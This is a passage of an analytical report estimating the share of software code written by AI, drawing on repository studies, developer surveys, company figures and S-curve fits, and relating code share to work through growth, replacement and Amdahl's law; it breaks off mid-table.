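| Measure | Code labelled as AI-generated | Earlier human code |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic warnings per 1,000 lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
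| High-risk warnings per 1,000 lines | 0.514 | 0.52 |
| Duplicated lines | 14.29% | 27.57% |
| Time until another developer changes the code | 28.28 days | 11.23 days |

By these measures the AI-written code was no worse than the human code, and in some ways better. The two kinds of code differed little in the first week, but after 30 and 90 days developers had edited the AI-written code more often. They were also slightly more likely to have followed it with a commit whose message contained a word such as "fix" or "revert". The extra work was concentrated in a small number of commits that people changed repeatedly.

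These results apply more to pasted chat answers than to agents. ChatGPT was the most common tool in the sample, and the AI commits were smaller than the human ones, whereas *Agentic Much?* found that agents' commits were larger. Developers who label AI-generated code may also check it more carefully than others.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) collected 35,361 comments that mentioned AI's help and traced the first later change to 12,996 of the pieces of code concerned. Developers were mostly tidying the code or adding features, though many of the changes were bug fixes. For the remaining pieces, the project's history was too short to show a later change. Searching for comments also produces false matches. To assemble 500 valid examples by hand, the researchers discarded 173 others, including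 one by a programmer whose first name was Claude.

Rahman and colleagues' results point the same way, since they found no consistent sign that agents' lines are shorter-lived than human ones. Together, the studies give little reason to discount the AI share heavily for poor quality, though they show that people keep working on AI-written code after merging it.

### Professional, hobby and automated projects

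Anyone can create a GitHub repository, and many contain homework, experiments or abandoned ideas. Liu and colleagues initially found 587,118 repositories with signs of AI-written commits, but only 12,770 of them, about 2%, had 100 stars or more. Some of the others surely belong to professionals, since a company's public code can be important without being popular. Still, counting every repository gives a lot of weight to projects that few people use. An earlier study cited in *Developers and generative AI* also found that projects disclosing AI-generated code tend to be small and have small teams.

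Copilot's agent opens 22.1% fewer pull requests on a weekend day than on a weekday, which Amplifying takes as a sign of use in companies. Claude Code, which accounts for 77% of the agent output that Amplifying can see, opens 1.3% more at weekends. Much of that output therefore probably comes from hobbyists or from agents that people leave running.

A single automated project can also raise the AI share of public code, even if no other programmers change how they work. Liu and colleagues report that Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks in a public repository that Anthropic created for a compiler. GitHub found that, among repositories created in 2026, those with an agent's configuration file had on average eight times as many commits as those without one. GitHub does not claim that the agents caused the difference, since people with ambitious projects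 may be more likely to set up an agent.

Ordinary automation, by contrast, lowers the agents' share of pull requests. Many projects use simple bots, not AI models, to open a pull request whenever outside software they depend on has a new version. These bots opened 13.8% of the pull requests in Amplifying's June sample. Leaving them out of the total would raise the agents' share from 17.4% to about 20%.

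GitHub's own 40% figure includes private repositories, where companies keep most of their code, so it should represent professional work better than any count of public code. But it also covers students and hobbyists, and the most active users of agents contribute the most pull requests. The share on a typical professional team could be well below or well above 40%.

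## Surveys of developers and managers

GitHub's counts mix professionals with students and hobbyists, and they miss most of the code that people accept from autocomplete or paste from a chat window. A survey can avoid both problems by covering only people who program for a living and all the code they write, including code in private repositories. But the answers are estimates from memory, since few programmers keep track of which lines they typed themselves. Most of these surveys also come from companies that sell tools to programmers or their managers.

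### How often programmers use AI

In April 2026 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked, "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?" According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37% said they used agents at work daily, up from 14% in the company's 2025 survey. Daily use was 40% among developers but 50% among senior executives, who presumably write much less code. Frequency of use is therefore a poor measure of how much code agents write.

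JetBrains, which makes code editors and sells AI coding tools, found much higher use of agents than Stack Overflow did. It surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July 2026. *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. A few months of growth may explain part of the gap, since the proportion using Claude Code alone rose from 18% in January to 39%.

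Survey results probably also depend on who responds. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. JetBrains sets quotas for each region and reweights the answers, partly to avoid relying too heavily on its own customers. Reweighting can correct for region or programming language, but not for AI enthusiasts being more likely to respond.

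DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, published by Google's research programme on software delivery. The median respondent had spent two hours interacting with AI on a recent workday, according to a talk on the results in the video library of IT Revolution, a conference organiser. Of those who used AI, 95% relied on it for a task they did regularly.

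### How much of their code they attribute to AI

JetBrains also asked respondents what percentage of the code they produced for work in the previous month was "fully generated by AI agents", what percentage they wrote with some AI assistance, and what percentage they wrote with none. Respondents answered separately for each category, and JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports averages of about 47%, 38% and 27%.

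Those averages add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges such as 21–40% and JetBrains used the middle of each range. Someone who chose 41–60% for all three categories would have a total of 151.5%. JetBrains removed the most unrealistic answers but kept answers like this one. Scaling the averages down to a total of 100% gives roughly 42% fully generated, 34% assisted and 24% manual.

Programmers varied widely around this average. About 31% of the respondents were what JetBrains calls agentic coders, whose agents wrote 84% of their code on average. Another 23% wrote most of their code by hand, and agents wrote about 10% of their code. Developers who worked mainly in C or C++ wrote 38% of their code by hand. In China, Japan and South Korea, about a third of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code, twice the proportion in Europe.

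Sonar, which sells software that checks code for faults, ran its survey earlier, in October 2025. It asked what percentage of the code people had committed or contributed was "generated or significantly assisted by AI tools". The average of 979 answers was 42% for 2025. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) plots this on a rising line:

| Year | AI-generated or significantly assisted code | Kind of answer |
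|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6% | recollection |
| 2024 | 19% | recollection |
| 2025 | 42% | estimate for a year not yet over |
| 2026 | 55% | expectation |
| 2027 | 65% | expectation |

The five annual figures all come from one October 2025 questionnaire. Its respondents expected growth to slow from 23 percentage points in 2025 to 13 in 2026 and 10 in 2027. They probably underestimated 2026, since JetBrains' respondents put fully generated code alone at 47% by that summer.

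Sonar surveyed only developers who had used AI at work in the past year. If one developer in ten used no AI, including them would lower the 42% only to about 38%. Correcting for enthusiasm among those who do use AI would be harder. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports that the 7,258 web developers in the 2026 State of Web Dev AI survey estimated, on average, that AI generated 56% of their code, double the 28% of the year before. beSpacific's summary of the findings, *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026), notes that a survey about AI tends to attract developers who already use it and care about it.

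New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) presents a survey that Hanover Research conducted for New Relic, which sells software for monitoring other software. The 200 respondents were all at manager level or above in the United States, at organisations that already used generative AI to develop software. They estimated the share of their organisation's weekly code that AI had generated or "significantly refactored" (reorganised without changing what it does). Of these respondents, 67% chose 51–75%, 10% chose 76–90%, 5% chose more than 90%, and the remaining 18% chose half or less.

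Taking the middle of each band gives an average of about 61%. This doesn't support New Relic's conclusion that the median organisation's codebase is now mostly not written by people, because the question covered a week's output, not the code built up over years, and a person may have written the code that AI later refactored. It is also unclear how well managers can estimate this share for a whole company. In the same survey, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human code, yet 74% said that at least a quarter of it needed significant rework. New Relic explains this by saying that the code looks good in review but fails in use, a problem its products address.

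### Where the 26.9% figure comes from

The claim that AI writes 26.9% of production code, the code in software that people use, is often presented as a measurement rather than an estimate. It comes from a talk by Laura Tacho, chief technology officer of DX, at the Pragmatic Summit in early 2026. DX sells software for measuring developers' productivity. According to ShiftMag's *This CTO Says 93% of Developers Use AI* (2026), the figure covered about 4.2 million developers between November 2025 and February 2026, and the share had been 22% in the previous quarter.

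DX's figure for the share of merged code written by AI comes from a survey, although Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* (2026) calls it "a direct measurement" and prefers it to surveys for that reason. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026) explains that DX asks developers how much of their merged code "they believe is written by AI". Reock, DX's deputy chief technology officer, gives the new share as 27.4%. Tacho's 26.9% is probably an earlier calculation from the same answers, since both follow a figure of 22% and both use data ending on 1 February.

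The 4.2 million is harder to explain. DX's report for the period (Reock 2026, *AI-assisted engineering*) covers close to 500 companies, which would have to employ about 8,400 developers each on average to reach that total. The previous quarter's report (Tacho, *AI-assisted engineering*) used records from about 135,000 developers at 435 companies, or roughly 310 each. Reock has since spoken of "millions of engineers" in DX's data, so the company may have drawn on a larger pool for this figure. The 4.2 million could also be a count of answers rather than people. Either way, the result would still reflect developers' beliefs rather than a measurement, however large the sample.

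DX compared the answers with its records of who used AI tools. Daily users said AI wrote 30.8% of their merged code, and monthly users said 24.5%. Developers with no record of using AI still reported 22.3%. DX attributes this to people using personal accounts that their employers can't see, and Sonar also found that personal accounts were common. But the six-point gap between daily and monthly users is surprisingly small, and some respondents may have guessed a plausible number.

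DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) puts the share at 52.7% for the second quarter of 2026. It also revises the two previous quarters to 24% and 34%, from the 22% and 27.4% that DX had published earlier. The dates may explain part of the revision, because the earlier first-quarter data stopped at the beginning of February. DX had also announced plans to compare developers' answers with an automatic count. Its July report lists which metrics come from surveys and which from automatic records, but the AI share is on neither list. If DX changed its method, some of the jump from 34% to 52.7% in a single quarter may come from that change.

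### Why the estimates cannot be averaged

The table sets out the main estimates by the people who answered and the code they were asked about.

| Survey | Period | Who answered | What the share covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | October 2025 | 979 people who had used AI at work | own code, generated or significantly assisted | average 42% |
| DX | October 2025 to February 2026 | developers at close to 500 companies | merged code, AI-written without major human changes | average 27.4% |
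| State of Web Dev AI | spring 2026 | 7,258 web developers who chose to take part | own code, AI-generated | average 56% |
| New Relic | first half of 2026 | 200 US managers at organisations using AI | organisation's weekly code, generated or significantly refactored | 67% of managers chose 51–75% |
| JetBrains | May to July 2026 | over 15,000 professional developers | own code for work last month, fully agent-generated | average 47% |
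| DX | April to June 2026 | developers at more than 500 companies | merged code, AI-authored | average 52.7% |

EconoTimes points out that averaging three figures that often appear together, Google's 75%, Sonar's 42% and New Relic's 67%, would not give a share for the industry, because their populations and definitions differ. New Relic's 67% is the proportion of managers who picked one answer band, not a share of code.

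A survey's wording alone can change its estimate substantially. JetBrains separated fully generated code from assisted code. On the scaled figures, the same developers would report an AI share of 42% if asked only about fully generated code, and 76% if asked about any code that AI had helped with. Sonar's phrase "significantly assisted" falls somewhere between these two definitions.

The average developer's estimate probably understates the AI share of all professional code, counted in lines, because developers who use AI heavily seem to produce more. If one programmer uses agents for 90% of 9,000 lines and another uses them for 10% of 1,000 lines, the average of their answers is 50%, but AI wrote 8,200 of the 10,000 lines, or 82%. In DX's first-quarter data, daily users merged a median of 2.4 pull requests a week and non-users 1.5.

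The JetBrains and DX surveys come closest to being comparable. Both asked about professional work in roughly the same months of 2026, and both tried to exclude code that a person had largely written. JetBrains put the AI share at 47% (42% after scaling) and DX put it at 52.7%. Around half is therefore a reasonable estimate for the average professional developer in mid-2026, though it could be well off. The upward trend is clearer than the exact level, because the AI share roughly doubled within a year in both the DX survey and the web developers' survey.

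### Hours saved

Surveys about time saved give much less consistent results. Atlassian, which makes software for planning and tracking projects, surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries for *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025). Almost all developers (99%) said AI saved them time, and 68% said it saved more than ten hours a week. That 68% includes 46% who reported saving 11 to 20 hours, 19% who reported 21 to 30, and 3% who reported more than 30, which is more than three quarters of a 40-hour week.

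A year later, the proportion saving ten hours or more a week had fallen to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% noticed less friction in their work than before AI. The tools are unlikely to have become much less useful in a year when agents got much better. Developers may have become more realistic, or started to count the time they spend correcting AI's work. They may also have forgotten how long tasks used to take as the tools became routine, or the mix of respondents may have changed.

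The surveys disagree about how much time AI saves and whether the savings are growing. Atlassian's 2025 respondents saved about 15 hours a week on average, using the midpoint of each response band. DX's respondents reported saving 3.6 hours a week in late 2025, and their average then rose to 3.9 while Atlassian's numbers fell.

Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* also misleadingly contrasts the 99% with 2024, claiming that "only 38%" of developers reported saving any time at all that year. The 2024 survey asked how much AI tools improved productivity, not how much time they saved. The answers were 30% not at all, 32% slightly, 22% moderately, 11% very and 5% extremely. The last three add up to 38%, so Atlassian seems to have counted everyone who answered "slightly" as saving no time.

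To estimate how many hours AI saved, developers have to imagine doing the same work without it. The research group METR found in an experiment that developers could misjudge even whether AI had made them faster. Estimates of the share of code that AI wrote are probably somewhat more reliable, though still rough, because they rely only on memory.

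## Fitting an S-curve to the figures

The AI share of code cannot keep doubling every year, as it did in two of the surveys, because one more doubling would take DX's 52.7% past 100%. Forecasters of technology adoption therefore usually fit an S-curve. They can use it to estimate when the AI share will pass 90%, for example, but the date depends heavily on where they expect the curve to flatten.

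### The logistic function and log-odds

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

- s(t) is the share at time t.
- K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens.
- t0 is the inflection point, the date when the share reaches half the ceiling and climbs fastest.
- r is the growth rate, which sets how steep the climb is.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

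With a ceiling of 100% and a growth rate of 0.2 per month, the share is 12% ten months before the inflection point, 50% at the inflection point, and 88% ten months after it.

The share on this curve grows at a rate of r × s × (1 − s/K). While the share is small, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As the share nears the ceiling, that factor falls towards zero and growth stops. Use of a new tool could grow this way because each user helps others learn about it, until few people who might want it are left.

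Dividing the share by what remains below the ceiling gives the odds, s / (K − s). On a logistic curve the odds equal e^(r(t − t0)), so their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is:

ln(s / (K − s)) = r(t − t0)

This is the equation of a straight line. The log-odds rise by r every month and pass zero at the inflection point, so two measurements are enough to draw the line and a third can test it. Equal steps along the line can represent different numbers of percentage points. With a ceiling of 100%, for example, going from 90% to 99% takes as long as going from 10% to 55%.

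Nobody can calculate log-odds without first choosing K, and two classic studies chose it in different ways.

### Hybrid corn and the choice of a ceiling

In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers took up hybrid corn, seed that breeders produce by crossing selected lines. He fitted a separate logistic curve for each state and for smaller crop-reporting districts. According to Sutch's *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, he used Department of Agriculture data on the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed.

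The fits reduced each area's history to three numbers, which Griliches (1960) described as the date of beginning, the relative speed and the final level. Some areas started late because breeders took longer to develop hybrids suited to local conditions and seed companies were slower to start selling there. The speed and the final level depended partly on how much farmers gained by switching. Where hybrid seed was less profitable, fewer farmers ever used it, so the final level differed between states.

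AI-written code may spread in the same uneven way. A start-up that builds websites could begin earlier, climb faster and end higher than a company that maintains old C programs for factory machines. The curve for the whole industry would then be a mixture of many curves and need not be logistic itself.

Fisher and Pry published a simpler model in 1971. They treated technological change as the replacement of an old way of doing a job by a new one, and assumed that once the new way had captured a few percent of the market, it would go on to take all of it. This sets the ceiling at 100% and leaves only the growth rate and the inflection point to estimate. The model is convenient for early forecasts because it needs little data. But fitting it cannot show whether AI will end up writing nearly all code, because the model assumes that it will.

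### Two curves through GitHub's figures

GitHub reported that agents drafted 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. With a ceiling of 100%, and taking the second figure as exactly 40%, the log-odds are:

- March: ln(17/83) = −1.59
- September: ln(40/60) = −0.41

The log-odds of the AI-written share rose by 1.18 in six months, or about 0.197 a month. At that rate, the share would pass 50% in early November 2026, 90% around October 2027, and 99% in the autumn of 2028.

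A 60% ceiling fits the same figures equally well. The log-odds are then ln(17/43) = −0.93 and ln(40/20) = 0.69, so the rate is faster, at 0.27 a month, and the inflection point falls in early July, before the second measurement.

| Month | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 60% |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 17% | 17% |
| June 2026 | 27% | 28% |
| September 2026 | 40% | 40% |
| December 2026 | 55% | 49% |
| March 2027 | 68% | 55% |
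| September 2027 | 88% | 59% |

The curves are 13 points apart by March 2027, so a new figure from GitHub for that month could probably show which one fits better. A figure for June 2026 would hardly help, because the curves differ by only about one point then, which is surely less than the uncertainty about which pull requests count as an agent's work.

An S-curve with any ceiling above 40% can fit these two points, and the points are uncertain. If "more than 40%" means 43%, the curve with a 100% ceiling reaches 90% after about 11 months instead of 13. GitHub also noticed activity picking up around June, so growth from March to September may not have followed a smooth curve. If growth was slow in spring and fast in summer, the current growth rate is higher than the six-month average.

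Fisher and Pry's ceiling of 100% may also be too high for this measure. Ordinary bots that update outside software opened 13.8% of the public pull requests in Amplifying's June sample. If GitHub includes such bots in its total and they keep a similar share, agents' share could not rise much above 86%, even if humans stopped opening pull requests.

GitHub's data so far poorly fits the assumption that the new method replaces the old one. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September. If that was 40% of the total, people and ordinary bots opened the other 165 million. In March agents drafted roughly 18 million, about a sixth as many, which at 17% of the total leaves around 90 million from everybody else. Pull requests without a detected agent therefore also rose, probably by more than half. Some of these must be the work of agents that GitHub could not detect, but total activity was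 clearly growing fast. GitHub's engineers counted 7.38 billion commits in September, more than five times as many as a year before, according to EconoTimes. If the total keeps growing, agents could reach 90% of pull requests while people open as many as they do now.

### Why early figures reveal little about the ceiling

When the share is far below the ceiling, the 1 in the logistic formula's denominator is tiny compared with the term beside it, so the formula reduces to roughly K × e^(−r × t0) × e^(rt), an exponential curve. Its starting level depends on K and t0 together, so a high ceiling with a late inflection point can look the same as a low ceiling with an early one. More early data doesn't help unless it is extremely precise.

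While the share of AI-written code is still low, S-curves with very different ceilings can fit the same figures. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) tracked pull requests co-authored by agents in a million repositories it considers critical. The agents' share rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Fitting an S-curve to those two figures gives a growth rate of 0.24 a month if the ceiling is 100% and 0.26 if it is 40%, so the two curves are nearly identical up to May 2026. By May 2027, the first reaches 67% and the second just over 35%.

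In May 2026 these projects were far behind GitHub's 17% for March, although the two counts used different methods. But their growth rate was, if anything, a little higher than GitHub's, so they may be behind mostly because they started later, like the states in Griliches's study that had to wait for a suitable corn hybrid.

Even seeing the inflection point would not be enough to determine the ceiling. The logistic curve is symmetrical, so its ceiling is exactly twice the share at that point, but real substitutions may not follow this rule. Easingwood, Mahajan and Muller (1981), in *A nonsymmetric responding logistic model for forecasting technological substitution*, let the effect of imitation change as a technology spreads, so the inflection point can fall somewhere other than half the ceiling. If growth in the AI share is fastest at 50%, a symmetrical curve implies a ceiling of 100%, but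 an asymmetrical one could level off at 70%.

The ceiling can also move. In *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, Knudson (1991) modelled how American farmers adopted semi-dwarf wheat. A dynamic model, which allowed the ceiling to shift, the technology to change and farmers to abandon it, fitted the data better than a static model with a fixed ceiling. Coding tools have changed much faster than wheat, so a ceiling estimated correctly for the tools of 2025 could be too low for those of 2027. The ceiling could also fall if companies decide that AI-written code costs too much to review or run.

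Anthropic's figures show how the method of counting can produce a fitted ceiling. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025 (assumed here to be 3%), about 50% in autumn 2025 by Redwood Research's estimate, and just over 80% in May 2026. If the ceiling is 100%, the log-odds of Claude's share rose by about 0.43 a month up to October 2025 and by 0.20 a month afterwards. A logistic curve passes through all three points if its ceiling is about 82%, barely above the latest figure.

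Gaps in Anthropic's count would keep the measured AI share below 100% even if nobody typed any code, so the fitted ceiling doesn't mean that people will go on writing 18% of the company's code. The ceiling is also unstable, and would rise to about 86% if the May figure were 84%.

### Google's three figures

Google has published three widely quoted figures for the share of its code that AI writes: 25% in October 2024, 50% in October 2025 and 75% in April 2026. With a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds are evenly spaced at −1.10, 0 and 1.10. The first step took twelve months and the second took six, so the rate of increase doubled from 0.09 a month to 0.18.

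No single logistic curve passes exactly through Google's three points. The rate on a logistic curve is constant, but with a ceiling of 100% the points give a different rate for each interval. Lowering the ceiling makes the mismatch worse, and at 80% the rate over the second interval is more than three times the rate over the first. A ceiling above 100% would be meaningless, and it would not help either, because proportional growth on a logistic curve always slows over time. Google's proportional growth sped up, with its share doubling in the first year and then growing by half in six months, a pace of 2.25 times a year.

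Rounding is too small to explain this. A straight line in log-odds between the first and last figures would put Google at about 59% in October 2025, well above the "nearly half" that Alphabet reported. The first figure was also rounded, but starting the line slightly above 25% would only raise its estimate for October 2025.

The dates matter much more. Ashkenazi said on 4 February 2026 that coding agents were writing "about 50%" of the company's code, with engineers reviewing it, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). If Google reached 50% only then, the first step took more than 15 months and the second took 11 weeks, so the second rate was six times the first. But Ashkenazi may have repeated a figure from the autumn, or the February statement may have covered only agents and the October statement all AI tools. If agents wrote 50% and assistants another 15%, the February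 total would have been 65%, which fits a steady climb from October to April.

A figure from April 2025 suggests a slow start. According to CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025), Pichai said that the measure had passed 30%, up from 25% in October 2024. CRN describes it as the number of employees accepting AI suggestions, not the share of code, so the comparison is uncertain. If the figures are comparable, the log-odds rose by only about 0.04 a month until April, then by about 0.14 a month until October 2025.

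This is roughly what would happen if autocomplete assistants were approaching a ceiling when agents arrived. Autocomplete can only finish what a programmer has started, so its share might have levelled off at around a third of the code. Agents can write whole changes, which would start a second curve with a higher ceiling. According to Semafor, Pichai described the work in April 2026 as "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents.

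But the probable change in Google's counting could have produced some of the jump. Two overlapping logistic curves would also need six parameters, three for each, and Google has published at most four numbers. A second curve is plausible, but Google's figures cannot confirm it, because a model with more parameters than data points can fit almost anything.

If growth had continued in a straight line from April 2026, Google would have reached 84% by October at the first interval's rate and 90% at the second's. A curve with a ceiling of 80% would have put it just under 80%. Google seems to have published no figure since April, so nobody outside the company can check which prediction is closest.

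### The dispute over time horizons

The AI share will probably keep rising for as long as models get better at programming, so the shape of that improvement over time matters too. METR measures it with a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. Unlike a share, which can't exceed 100%, a time horizon has no fixed upper limit and could in principle grow exponentially for years.

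METR estimates the horizon with the same logistic function that describes the spread of hybrid corn. If a task takes a person L minutes and the model's horizon is h minutes, the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + (L/h)^β), where β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With β equal to 1, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes would succeed on two thirds of 30-minute tasks and a third of two-hour tasks.

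Under this formula, exponential growth in the horizon is compatible with an S-curve in the share of tasks that AI can do. If the horizon grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and so do the log-odds of success on tasks of any given length. The success rate on eight-hour tasks, for example, would therefore climb along a logistic curve towards 100%. The ceiling of 100% is again an assumption of the formula, and it applies to the kind of task that METR tests, not to everything a programmer does.

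METR's 2025 study covered 28 models and 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. METR also tried fitting a logistic curve, but reported that its inflection point would be far in the future.

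Ge, Bastani and Bastani disputed this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 leading models in METR's data and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025, already past. On this fit, progress was about to slow down.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two sides measured a curve's errors. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counted equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. A 20% miss is 0.4 minutes for a model with a two-minute horizon and 32 minutes for one with a 160-minute horizon. After squaring, the second miss counts 6,400 times as much as the first. Their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the few newest models, whose horizons had been rising in a nearly straight line. By their measure, the logistic curve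 had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR did not fit its curve to minimise that error. They also acknowledge that they tested each curve only on the data used to fit it.

They also proposed an explanation for why growth had looked exponential. In their model, a system's horizon is the product of two abilities, each with its own S-curve. One is the base ability that a model gains from training on more data at a larger scale. The other is reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering, which OpenAI's o1 model introduced in September 2024. They estimated the inflection point as November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. They proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then grows at a declining proportional rate as each ability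 matures, and flattens after the last one. They expected a plateau unless there was another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

The plateau has not appeared. An S-curve with its inflection point in June 2025 levels off at twice the horizon at that date. The best models then had horizons of an hour or two, so the ceiling would have been only a few hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November 2026, METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

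METR's original trend was also too low. Doubling every seven months from about one hour in March 2025 would have given roughly seven hours by November 2026. The change of tasks makes the comparison inexact but is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Ge and colleagues described their work as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a firm forecast, and said the data alone could not rule out either. Their two-part model could also be consistent with the new figures if a breakthrough after reasoning has started a third S-curve. But a model that can always add another curve is very hard to test, and forecasting with it requires knowing when the next breakthrough will come.

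## What a share of code says about the share of work

Fisher and Pry's model explains an S-curve by replacement, so each gain for the new method is a loss for the old one. That was nearly true of hybrid corn, because a farmer who planted an acre with hybrid seed could not also plant it with the old kind. But the total amount of code can grow, so the AI share can climb along a perfect S-curve towards 100% while people write as much as before.

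### The same curve without replacement

Call the amount of code that AI writes each month A and the amount that people write H. The AI share is A / (A + H). Suppose that H stays flat and A grows exponentially from a starting level A0 at a rate g, so that A = A0 × e^(gt). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A gives:

share = 1 / (1 + (H/A0) × e^(−gt))

This is the logistic function, with a ceiling of 100%, a growth rate of g, and an inflection point on the date when AI's output equals people's.

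The odds are A/H, so the log-odds are ln A − ln H. They rise at the growth rate of AI's output minus that of people's. A rise of 0.2 a month could mean that AI's output is growing at a rate of 0.2 a month while people's stays flat, or that AI's is growing at a rate of 0.1 while people's is shrinking at the same rate.

At the online shop, people write 2,000 lines of code a week and AI tools write 500. In the growth case, AI's output doubles every four months while people keep writing 2,000 lines. In the replacement case, the shop never needs more than 2,500 lines a week, and AI takes over the lines people used to write.

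| Month | AI share | Growth: lines by AI | Growth: lines by people | Replacement: lines by AI | Replacement: lines by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 500 | 2,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 8 | 50% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 16 | 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 24 | 94% | 32,000 | 2,000 | 2,353 | 147 |

A reader would need the number of lines as well as the AI share to tell which shop they were looking at. GitHub and Anthropic, two of the sources for the AI share, have published enough data to attempt this.

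### Pull requests on GitHub

GitHub's figures look more like growth than replacement. If agents' share of pull requests had reached 40% by September 2026, pull requests from everyone else rose from about 90 million in March to about 165 million in September. Claw Times (2026), citing a report in The Information, says agents' pull requests rose from roughly 4 million in September 2025 to more than 17 million in March 2026, close to the 18 million that GitHub's figures imply for March.

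The rise was smaller if "more than 40%" means well above 40%. If the agents' 110 million were 45% of the total, everyone else would account for 134 million. Everyone else's number would have stayed at 90 million only if the agents' share had been 55%, and GitHub would hardly have described 55% as "more than 40%".

The log of the number of agents' pull requests rose by about 0.30 a month between March and September, but the log-odds of their share rose by only 0.20 a month, because everyone else's pull requests also grew, at a log rate of about 0.10 a month.

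Merged pull requests offer a rough check. Projects merged an average of 43.2 million a month in the year covered by GitHub's 2025 report, and about 108 million a month (1.3 billion in total) in the year to September 2026. Agents opened about 400 million during that later year, if their pull requests grew steadily between the three dates with known counts. Even if projects merged all of those, everyone else's would come to about 900 million, or 75 million a month. That is far more than the year before, unless GitHub changed how it counts.

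"Everyone else" includes people typing by hand, people who use autocomplete or chat, ordinary bots, and agents that GitHub failed to detect. If people started the same number of pull requests in September as in March, then about 75 million of the 165 million came from bots or undetected agents. If all 75 million came from undetected agents, the true agent share was about 67%, which is higher than GitHub reported, but the number of pull requests people started still didn't fall.

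New users probably don't explain much of the rise. GitHub had more than 180 million developers in 2025 and gained one every second, which adds about 16 million, or 9%, in six months. Pull requests from everyone else rose by roughly 50% to 80%. Newcomers could account for more of this if they were unusually active, but many of them probably do very little.

### Lines per engineer at Anthropic

Anthropic's code per engineer grew eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code, which leaves less than 20% for people, or less than 1.6 times the total 2024 volume per engineer. Because Claude wrote very little of the company's code in 2024, the published figures are consistent with engineers writing up to 60% more code themselves than they did before Claude took over most of it.

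They probably write less than that, since the unattributed lines also include some by Claude and some by ordinary programs. People write more than they did in 2024 only if they type more than 12.5% of today's merged lines (ignoring any automatically generated code in the 2024 total). In the invented breakdown used earlier for Anthropic's count, people wrote 9% of the lines, which would be 72% of the 2024 volume. One employee whom Anthropic quotes had written no code for about five months.

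The change may have come in two stages. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reports that code per person was 2.5 times the 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, before reaching the eightfold figure. If Claude wrote about half of the code in late 2025, as Greenblatt estimated for that autumn, then people wrote the other half, which was 1.25 times the 2024 volume. So Claude's share probably rose from almost nothing to about half without people writing any less. If people's own output has fallen since, most of the fall must have come in 2026, when the total rose fastest. Greenblatt's estimate is too rough to support more than this.

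### Amdahl's law

Even if programmers had stopped typing code, that would not show how much of their work AI had taken over. The usual way to relate the share of code to the share of work is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speed of the whole.

Suppose AI does a fraction f of a job, and does it k times as fast as a person would. The job then takes (1 − f) + f/k of the time it used to take. If AI is so fast that its own part takes almost no time, the second term disappears, and:

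speedup = 1 / (1 − f)

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and an hour and a half of that is writing code. If AI writes all the code instantly, the job takes eight and a half hours. The AI share of code is 100%, but the speedup is only 1.18 times. If someone then has to spend an extra half hour checking the AI's code, the job takes nine hours and the speedup falls to 1.11 times.

The hour and a half is realistic for an ordinary developer. In a post about EngThrive, its framework for measuring engineering productivity, Microsoft says developers spend roughly 15% of their day writing new code, or 25% to 30% if testing and debugging are included. Atlassian uses 16% for coding. The best direct measurement comes from software that runs inside code editors. Software.com's undated *Global Code Time Report* found that more than 250,000 developers averaged 52 minutes a day actively writing or editing code,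 about 11% of an eight-hour day. Kwa assumes a much higher 50% for researchers at AI companies, roughly the median answer when people were asked what was reasonable.

| Kind of work | Part of working time | Largest speedup if AI did all of it instantly |
|---|---|---|
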